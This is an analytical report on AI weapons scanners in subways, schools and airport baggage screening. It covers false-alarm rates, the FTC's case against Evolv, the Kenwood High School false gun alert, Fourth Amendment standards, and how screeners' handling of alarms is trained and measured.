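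A PPV of 9% is better than an airport lane is likely to achieve, mainly because at least one rider in 230 had a knife. But the figure may overstate the scanner's performance. ArcaMax reports that the police gave no details of the knives, and New Yorkers may legally carry many small ones. The figures also don't include weapons the scanners missed, so nobody can calculate a hit rate. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that the police did not disclose how long each screening took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused. The whole pilot averaged about 91 scans a day, so it hardly tested whether the scanners could cope with a rush hour.

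### Thirty alarms for every hundred students

Schools scan far more people and have a much higher alert rate. Baltimore City now has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools, with about 14,000 entries in total each morning. In the 2025–26 school year, officials told a city committee that roughly 30% of these entries triggered an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school. If each alert took 20 seconds to check, an average school would spend 52 minutes of staff time on them every morning, and nearly all would be triggered by laptops, cans and drink containers.

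The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. A month of school days produces more than 80,000 alerts, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts caused by a weapon, is tiny by any count. Fewer false alarms would shorten the queue, but the PPV would still be close to zero, because even at the subway's false alarm rate the schools would have had about 600 alerts a day and found only one BB gun.

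| Place | Alarms | What staff found | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 | 130 | 12 knives, no guns | 9% |
| Baltimore City schools, 2023 pilot | Not published | A real weapon behind fewer than 1% of alarms | Below 1% |
| Baltimore City schools, 2025–26 | About 4,200 a day | One BB gun | Below 0.01% |

The district's chief of staff said the system seemed to be a deterrent, since it was finding so little. That could be true, but the scanner would also find little if students had never brought weapons or if it missed the ones they brought. Granite School District in Utah made a somewhat stronger claim, telling KSL of a "strong correlation" between installing Evolv and a drop in weapons on campus. Without similar schools for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the drop to credit to the scanners. Granite's four-year lease costs $280,000 and the staff who run the machines cost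 $250,000 a year, so over four years the staff cost more than three times as much as the scanners.

In another district, Rockford, Illinois, scanners detected five knives but repeatedly raised alarms on laptops, according to data obtained by NBC Chicago. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose AI detection system identified six real firearms. Calculating a PPV also requires the number of alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a different product, Wi-AI, which it had agreed to help train, after the system kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real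 settings.

### The case against Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving customers by advertising that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners had missed weapons in schools but flagged binders and water bottles.

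In the most serious example, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner in New York State in October 2022 and used it to stab another student. Gizmodo reports that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%.

If guards searched half of all students at random, they would select about half of those carrying knives. A scanner that sends half of all harmless students to a search therefore improves on random selection only to the extent that it detects more than half of the knives. Its detection rate at that school after the change is unknown. In a 2021 test at an Ohio soccer stadium, Evolv's scanner detected knives 58% of the time, but at a different setting and with older software. The organisation that ran the test warned that its results do not carry over directly to schools, and Evolv says it has improved the system since.

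The settlement bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without reliable evidence. It also let some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) excludes schools that ran a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more units, presumably because they had a better chance to discover the system's limitations. The order imposes no fine, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

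### Kenwood High School: the cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The county's Omnilert system searches footage from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. Staff who receive an alert can therefore look at the object, which a guard at a walk-through scanner cannot do. Staff at Kenwood checked the alert and correctly concluded that there was no gun, but armed police still came.

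Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a lift with three friends after football practice, with a bag of Doritos, when Omnilert sent an alert about him at 7:04 pm. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and Omnilert's monitoring team had approved the image. The alert went to five people from the school system and ten from the county police.

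Under Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure, safety staff decide whether to validate an alert and call the police or cancel it. Everyone else receives alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). By 7:06, two safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert.

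The school's principal had received the alert too. She opened the linked video on her phone and enlarged the picture. The state's Inspector General for Education later found that zooming in could make a user overlook the text message canceling the alert, The Baltimore Banner reports. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

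At least six police cars came. The complaint says that many of the officers had drawn their guns, and that they made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says the police searched only one of them. The police found no gun. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had told her the grounds were clear.

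The students sued the district, the police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, which conflicts with the Inspector General's finding that she had not seen it. The suit also alleges the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has ruled on these claims.

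On either account, the human check was correct and fast, but it failed because its result did not reach the people who acted. At an airport, the officer's decision to clear a bag also releases it. At Kenwood, the alert reached the reviewers and people who could call the police at the same time, and each recipient then had to notice a separate text message cancelling it. People also seem to have dropped the uncertainty from the report as they passed it on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, summarising an Ars Technica article, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the officers who arrived were looking for an armed person.

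The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app in place of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. It could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because nobody produced attendance logs. A stricter remedy would be to send alerts to the reviewers alone and forward only those they validate. With a real gun, that would delay the warning by a minute or two, which is a serious cost, though perhaps a smaller one than it sounds. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, faster than any alert could have brought help. (Omnilert was running there too, but the gun was never in view of its cameras.)

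Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit and some news reports describe this as "more than 99% false positives", which slightly overstates the finding, because an alert on a police officer's holstered gun would be correct but need no response. Still, that 1% is far below the 90% confidence rating on the alert. Such a rating typically measures how closely an image resembles the guns in the training data. It doesn't account for how rarely students carry guns, so anyone who reads it as a 90% chance of a gun will greatly overestimate the risk.

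### What an alarm entitles an officer to do

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. What counts as reasonable depends on the place, and so does how much justification an alarm must provide for a search.

| Setting | What the law requires | Role of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoint | No suspicion of the individual | Justifies a closer search |
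| Scan of everyone at a school entrance | Usually no suspicion of the individual | Justifies checking the marked item |
| School staff search one student | Reasonable grounds | Has to supply the grounds, or part of them |
| Police stop and frisk someone | Reasonable suspicion, including that the person is armed | Has to supply the suspicion, or part of it |
| Police arrest someone | Probable cause | Rarely enough by itself |
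| Private guards at a venue | The Fourth Amendment generally does not apply | Depends on the terms of entry |

Airport screening is an administrative search, which serves a general safety purpose and applies to everybody. In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), a federal appeals court held that passengers who have started screening cannot stop it by offering to leave. In *United States v. Hartwell* (2006), another court approved a checkpoint search partly because officers searched more intrusively only after a milder step gave them a reason to. On this view, an airport alarm with a PPV of 1.5% poses no legal problem, because officers needed no suspicion to start the search.

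In *In re Latasha W.* (1998), a California appeals court upheld searches at a school entrance with hand-held metal detectors. Staff had no suspicion of any particular student and asked students to reveal whatever had set off the device. Away from the entrance, *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) requires reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence of wrongdoing. In *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), the Supreme Court described this standard as a "moderate chance" of finding such evidence.

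It is less clear which rule applies in the subway. *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006) allowed New York police to search riders' bags for explosives without suspicion, under a program that let riders refuse and leave. But in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was ordinary crime control. A court could see scanning for guns and knives as similar to either case. If it treated the scanning as crime control, police would need suspicion of each rider they searched, and the alert might be their only basis for it.

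### Can an alert that is usually wrong supply the grounds?

Courts have avoided setting a percentage for reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court said only that it requires considerably less than 51% accuracy. An alert that is wrong more often than right could therefore meet the standard, though perhaps not one that is wrong 99 times in 100.

The most helpful precedent for the police is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), about a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, unless the defendant shows otherwise. A scanner with a test certificate might benefit from the same reasoning. But a controlled test can contain a much higher share of targets than real life. Software with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate is right in 95% of its alarms when half the test bags contain a weapon,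 and in under 2% when one bag in a thousand does. The dog in *Harris* had at least sniffed the truck of a visibly nervous driver whom an officer had already stopped. Myers made the statistical argument before that ruling, in *Detector Dogs and Probable Cause* (2006), and concluded that a dog's alert should not be enough by itself.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), police frisked a young man at a bus stop after an anonymous caller said he was carrying a gun. They found one, but the Supreme Court held that the tip did not justify the frisk and refused to relax the standard for tips about guns. It left open whether officials at schools and airports could search people on weaker evidence.

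*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) is the closest case to Kenwood. A camera misread a number plate and reported the car as stolen. Police stopped the driver at gunpoint and handcuffed her without first comparing her plate with the alert. A federal appeals court let her case go ahead because a jury could find that officers who had not checked the alert lacked reasonable suspicion. Under this ruling, an officer who could have looked at the picture but didn't is in a weak position, regardless of the alarm's PPV.

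Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends partly on the kind of search. In *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court approved a sobriety checkpoint that led to the arrest of 1.6% of drivers. The checkpoint stopped everyone briefly and needed no suspicion. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a judge who found the city's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional noted that only 1.5% of frisks had uncovered a weapon. Officers were supposed to frisk a person only if they had reason to think that particular person was armed.

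Bambauer (2015) argues in *Hassle* that courts should also count how many innocent people a method of choosing suspects exposes to searches. Baltimore City's scanners do badly by that measure because they flag about three in ten students every morning, even though each search is mild.

An alert with a PPV below 1% can therefore probably justify looking at the image, or briefly checking a bag at an entrance where everyone is scanned. It very probably cannot justify handcuffs, and a cancelled alert is even weaker grounds. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), a stop based on another department's bulletin depends on the grounds the issuer had. If a court applied that rule to Kenwood, the reviewers' cancellation would leave the stop with very little support. The individual officers might still have a defence if they relied in good faith on the school's call, but that would depend heavily on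 whether they had the picture on their screens.

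## Display, training and monitoring

The false alert at Kenwood High School came with a confidence rating of 90%. Most baggage software shows the officer only a frame, without such a rating. An airport can try to improve officers' decisions about alarms by changing this display, teaching officers more about the software or giving them better working conditions. It also needs a way to find out whether these changes help, because a wrongly cleared bag usually goes undetected.

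### A frame, a label or a score

A plain frame shows the officer where to look but not what to look for. Most of the products in CASRA's survey can also show a category, such as "knife", as text on the frame or as a colour explained in a legend. With a label, the officer can check for specific features, such as a knife's blade and handle. But the software can mislabel an item it has framed correctly, and CASRA warns that such errors will become more frequent as the categories get finer. An officer who reads "power bank" above a gun part might see something roughly like a power bank and stop checking. A few broad labels are probably the best compromise, though no published experiment seems to have tested them with airport officers.

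Evidence on confidence scores is mixed and comes mostly from other fields. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, low scores made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer. High scores slightly increased trust but slightly reduced performance, probably because participants relied on the AI too much. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, participants made better decisions when they saw the AI's confidence, although one said they weren't sure whether to trust the confidence level.

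The most direct test with baggage is Zhou's experiment with simulated subway bags, which used words instead of numbers. Each participant judged 100 images with each of three alarm formats and had nine seconds per image. The plain alarm labelled each image "danger" or "safe". The graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for images on which the software was less sure. The third format hid the images the software judged safe, so participants checked only the flagged ones. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed the results of 18, but the paper explains only one of the exclusions.

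Participants' sensitivity (*d′*) rose with the software's reliability only with the plain alarm. With the graded alarm, sensitivity was highest when the software was right 80% of the time and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the software's own 2.56. The drop between 80% and 90% could be due to chance, since sensitivity with the graded alarm did not differ significantly across the three reliability levels. The graded alarm was significantly worse than the plain one only at 90%.

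Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused people who could have done well by simply following the software. The messages alone seem unlikely to explain the whole drop in performance. For someone who errs equally often on both kinds of image, a fall in *d′* from about 2.8 to 1.87 means roughly ten more errors per 100 images. Only 16 of the 100 images carried one of the two hesitant messages, so participants must have got most of those wrong, or the format must also have made them worse at judging the clear cases. The group had only six people, so one or two confused participants could have produced much of the effect.

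Zhou concludes that designers should use graded alarms for less reliable software and plain ones for more reliable software. Airports can't easily apply this, because "reliability" here means the share of all images the software judges correctly. At a checkpoint where nearly every bag is harmless, software with a 5% false alarm rate is right on about 95% of images, even if only 3.5% of its alarms are right. Officers there have good reason to want to know which alarms are more likely to be right.

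The third format resembles alarm-only viewing. Of the three formats, participants had the least faith in this one at 70% and 80% reliability and the most at 90%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Zhou did not compare detection in this format with detection in the other two, so the experiment shows at most that people may feel comfortable with hidden images, not that they find as many weapons.

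### Letting the grade decide which bags to search

A score could also determine what happens to the bag, so that the officer doesn't have to interpret the score. At the 90% level, Zhou's software showed "danger" for 24 of the 30 images with a prohibited item and 3 of the 70 harmless ones. It showed "warning" for 3 more images with an item and 4 more harmless ones. If the software performed the same way on 10,000 bags, 20 of them containing an item, about 3.6% of the "danger" alarms would be correct, compared with 0.35% of the "warning" alarms.

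If missing an item is as bad as 100 unneeded searches, the threshold for a search is 1%. The airport could then search every "danger" bag and let officers clear a "warning" bag by looking at the image. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 searches, the threshold is 0.1%, and officers need to search bags of both grades unless the image clearly identifies the object. The rule would again have to vary by type of item.

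### Explaining why the software raised an alarm

The display could also show officers why the software raised an alarm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, tested two kinds of explanation online with 280 people who were not officers. One highlighted the part of the image that had most influenced the software, and the other showed two similar objects from the software's training images. A control group saw no explanation.

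The software was right on 12 bags, then wrong on three easy ones in a row, then right on 24 more. Participants could open a bag to learn what was in it, but doing so meant a 10-second wait. The kind of explanation the display gave significantly affected how often participants went along with the software while it was wrong.

The experiment differed from a real lane. Two thirds of the bags on which the software was right contained a prohibited item, and participants in a pilot had found 91% of the items without any help. If the software mistakes a pen for a knife, showing similar training images might help an officer see why, but it might also make the pen look more like a knife. Before adding explanations to a screen that officers read in seconds, an airport should test them with its own officers and measure wrongly cleared items as well as trust.

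Participants in the pilot asked for explanations more often when the image was difficult. This suggests that it would be sensible to offer explanations on request, so that officers could call one up for a doubtful object without having to look at one for obvious items such as zips.

### Facts about the software are not enough

Officers might judge alarms better if they knew more about how the software works. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly gave 33 officers either basic or detailed information about APID. They then tested the officers' knowledge and asked them to explain X-ray images on which the software had been right or wrong. The explanations measured the officers' mental models, or how well they understood the software's behaviour in actual cases.

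Officers with the detailed information scored higher on knowledge, but the researchers found no improvement in their mental models and no increase in their trust in the software. Within that group, officers who liked working with technology reported more trust than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that details may increase trust among officers who like working with technology and reduce it among the others.

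With about 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The test also did not measure whether officers cleared the right alarms. But someone could plausibly learn that the software recognises shapes and still not see why it drew a frame around a particular bag support.

*Some cues are more equal than others* reports an experiment in which Chavaillaz and colleagues briefly warned half of 120 students that the software could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike. The warning did not improve detection. Warned students took 1.59 seconds to report a weapon, compared with 1.37 seconds for the others. When the software was less reliable, they also took about a second longer over harmless bags.

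The warning didn't correct students' opinion of the software either. Students whose software was right 91% of the time underestimated its reliability by about 20 percentage points, and those whose software was right 72% of the time underestimated it by 10. The warning's one benefit was that students perceived a lower workload in the hardest condition, where the software was unreliable and its mistakes looked absurd.

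The same experiment suggests that officers would do better to practise telling weapons from objects that resemble them. Sensitivity was 2.14 among students who saw false alarms on objects that resembled weapons, and 2.57 among those who saw them on objects such as a plastic box. (The abstract reverses this result.) The difference fits the expectation that better software will leave officers with the harder false alarms. Knowing that the software confuses pens with knives does little to help officers who make the same mistake.

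Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend longer, interactive training with examples and feedback, and Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing actual APID decisions or practising with the software. A training set should therefore mix harmless objects that triggered alarms in the airport's own lanes with real knives in similar positions. It should also include true alarms that officers have wrongly dismissed in tests. Trainers would need to tell officers that true alarms are far more common in the exercise than at work. They might still prefer a high share of true alarms, because it gives officers practice in acting on an alarm, which the cry-wolf effect makes them less likely to do.

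### Twenty minutes at the screen

The EU limit of about 20 minutes of continuous viewing probably comes from research on simpler tasks, in which people watch for a single faint signal. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested longer sessions at an airport over four months. They randomly assigned officers to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 19 kept to the usual limit, while 22 could view images for up to an hour in a quiet room and stop whenever they felt tired.

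The second group's sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, compared with 21 in the first. Both groups found about 86% of the projected threats. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when officers had many images to view per minute. They also worked faster and sent fewer bags to search as time went on, perhaps to save effort. The researchers think airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, which fits the officers' view that about 32 minutes was ideal.

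Airports shouldn't extend this result to a crowded checkpoint without a trial. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), as summarised by Buser and colleagues, found a steeper decline when officers viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, with the hit rate dropping from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. A fixed session length also removes the freedom to stop early, which may have protected the officers in the field study. Busy officers may also rely more on the alarms, as people in other experiments relied more on automation when they were busy.

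Working in a quieter room away from the checkpoint seems to help officers detect slightly more threats. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared remote and checkpoint viewing at one European airport. The study covered 642,035 projected threats over two years, and all 1,482 officers had worked in both places. The hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room. Officers at the checkpoint missed about 13% of the threats, so remote viewing prevented roughly one miss in eleven.

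Officers in the remote room reported threats faster, but spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images in which they missed a threat. This could mean they had become more willing to send bags to be searched, since they couldn't see the resulting queue. The airport's data contained no false alarm rates, so the researchers could not tell whether officers had become more willing to order searches or better at recognizing threats. Misunderstandings with a distant search officer could also offset some of the benefit of the quiet room.

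In both studies, differences between officers mattered far more than the room or the time spent working. In the field study, these differences explained more than five times as much of the variation in hits as all the measured working conditions combined. Selecting and training officers well is therefore likely to achieve more than rearranging their shifts, if managers can tell which officers need help.

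### Figures a manager can read from the log

The share of alarms that officers clear is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a very poor measure of whether they clear the right ones. The table illustrates this using the example with 10,000 bags and 517 alarms. It compares the officer who wrongly clears 5% of the true alarms with one who clears half of them. Both clear 90% of the false alarms.

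| Measure | Officer clears 5% of true alarms | Officer clears 50% of true alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms cleared | 87% | 89% |
| Searches that find an item | 26% | 15% |
| Cleared bags that contain an item | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The second officer lets through ten times as many marked items, but clears only two percentage points more of the alarms. A sudden change in the share of alarms cleared is still worth investigating, because a software update may have changed the false alarms or a new supervisor may have put pressure on staff at the search table.

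The share of searches that find an item distinguishes the two officers better, but it is easy to distort. An officer who refers only the most obvious guns and knives will find items in a high share of searches while clearing everything doubtful. In the example, the share is also based on only 17 finds in 10,000 bags, which several officers may have viewed. Managers need to consider it together with the number of items found, and to count pocket knives separately from oversized bottles.

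Agreement between officers doesn't depend on finding any items. A second officer judges a random sample of the same images without knowing what the first one decided. The raw percentage flatters them, however. If two officers each cleared 87% of alarms at random, they would agree on 77% of the images. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

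When two officers agree on 80% of images, kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is only about 0.1. When they agree on 95%, it is about 0.8. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the officers are right, because both may mistake the same explosive for cheese. The images they disagree on are more useful, since they show a trainer which objects officers find ambiguous.

### What covert tests and projected threats measure

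Measuring how many threats officers miss requires presenting them with known threats. Covert tests do this for the whole process, including the search, but they are too rare to judge individual officers. At the airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), tested officers had an average of 2.5 relevant tests each in four years.

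Threat image projection (TIP) produces far more data, because the system records whether the officer reports each threat image it inserts. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries require TIP, and airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 officers between 2015 and 2019. They first asked how many images an airport needs before it can trust an officer's score, since one officer may happen to get easier images than another. They split each officer's results at random into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed across all officers. This gave them the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers. Reliability ranges from 0, if the scores are pure luck, to 1, if luck plays no part.

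Reliability rose with the number of images just as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many images, and raising it to 0.9 takes almost four times as many. At this airport, about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups of officers. For decisions about an individual officer, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

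Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves considerable uncertainty about an individual officer's true hit rate. If measured hit rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, as they did in the field study of session length, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. An officer who scores 80% could have a true hit rate anywhere from 74% to 86%. A manager who retrains everyone scoring below 78% will therefore retrain some officers whose true hit rate is above that cut-off.

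The test also became less informative over time, because hit rates rose until many officers were close to the maximum and there was little difference to measure. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of officers had seen fewer than that. Hit rates may have risen because officers became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the projected items. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

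The study also tested whether a good TIP score means that an officer can find real items. In 1,184 covert tests, officers found 79% of the items. An officer whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of passing, which would raise a typical 79% to about 85%. TIP is therefore a valid, though modest, way to compare officers. Hit rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests, so TIP overstates the share of real items that officers find. Some projected threats look artificial, which may make them easier to spot.

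TIP can't replace covert tests. It doesn't test the bag search, and an officer who relies on it may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected no threat. This airport's system also recorded only hits and misses, so officers could raise their score by sending more harmless bags to search.

### Does the software mark the projected threat?

The scanners in this large analysis had no automated explosives detection, so its TIP results measure how well officers search an image, but not how well they judge an alarm. On a lane with APID or EDS, TIP can measure alarm judgment only if the projected threat gets a frame like the one a real threat would get.

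Automated detection may not mark a simulated threat inserted into the X-ray picture for training or monitoring. CASRA reports that APID software for flat-image scanners, when it runs on a separate computer, typically sits between the scanner and the monitor. If the scanner inserts the threat before sending out the picture, this software can analyse and mark it. Software inside the scanner may analyse the bag before the insertion and so miss the threat. An EDS works from X-ray measurements of the real bag, so a threat that exists only in the displayed picture would not set off an alarm unless the manufacturer also simulated one. Airports should ask the manufacturer about each combination of scanner and software.

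Whether the software marks projected threats has a large effect on what officers learn. Suppose TIP adds 290 threats to the example with 10,000 bags, the same 2.9% rate as at the airport in the study. If the software never marks them, 292 of the 310 real and projected threats have no frame. Daily feedback would teach officers that threats are nearly always outside the frames and that a frame is nearly always wrong. They could earn excellent TIP scores while dismissing half of the true alarms.

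If the software frames 90% of the projected threats, as it does real ones, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 3.5% to about 37%. Officers comply more when more alarms are correct, so threat image projection (TIP) might counteract the cry-wolf effect. Framing every projected threat would go too far, because officers could score well by following the frames and would get no practice at finding what the software misses.

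Projected threats should probably carry frames about as often as the software frames real ones, with separate hit rates reported for marked and unmarked threats. The rate for marked threats shows how often officers dismiss a true alarm, and the rate for unmarked threats shows how often they find what the software missed. Some systems can also show recorded images of whole bags, including harmless ones. By putting false frames on some of the harmless bags, an airport could also measure how well officers clear false alarms. Under alarm-only viewing, every projected threat would need a frame, because officers would never see the unmarked ones.

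Maguire and Dunn have already evaluated TIP for alarm decisions. They did so for the US aviation regulator on the CTX 5000, a CT scanner for checked bags that raised explosives alarms automatically. Officers using it had to decide whether a bag that set off an alarm was harmless or held a real threat. A TIP score should measure the same skill on a lane with automatic alarms.

### Searching a sample of cleared bags

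An airport can also check officers' clearances directly by searching some of the bags they cleared after an alarm. The system has to choose these bags at random, and only after the officer has decided, or officers will be more careful with bags they expect to be checked. Some national security plans already require hand searches of a set percentage of bags, according to Buser and colleagues, so an airport might be able to use part of that quota for these checks.

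Suppose staff search 300 randomly chosen cleared bags and find nothing. This doesn't prove that the error rate, the share of cleared bags with a prohibited item, is zero. If the true rate were *e*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* bags would be (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

*e* = 3 / *n*.

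If staff search 300 bags whose alarms were cleared and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.2%, they have to search about 1,500 bags and find nothing. At two minutes a search, the first audit takes 10 hours of staff time and the second takes 50. In the example, a lane has to screen about 33,000 bags to produce 1,500 cleared alarms, which takes a week of continuous operation at 200 bags an hour.

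The smaller audit is good at catching serious failures. If officers cleared half of the true alarms, 2% of the cleared bags would contain an item, and the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 0.2%. But the audit can't confirm that officers are doing well. For the better officer in the table, 0.2% of cleared bags contain an item, and about 45% of such audits would find at least one, so a manager who treated a single find as proof of failure would often blame a good officer.

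Searches that miss items weaken the result. If staff find only 80% of the items present, the bound after 300 empty searches rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Auditors should therefore empty the bag and X-ray it again, as the staff at Juneau did, and look for more than the object in the frame. The sample should also include enough alarms of each type, because officers who correctly clear a thousand zips may still mishandle framed blocks of organic material.

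An audit of this kind is impractical for bombs, because showing that fewer than one cleared bag in a million contained one would take about three million searches without a find. Airports can measure how often officers clear a bag with a bomb in it only by planting threats themselves, in covert tests and in projected images that carry the software's frame.
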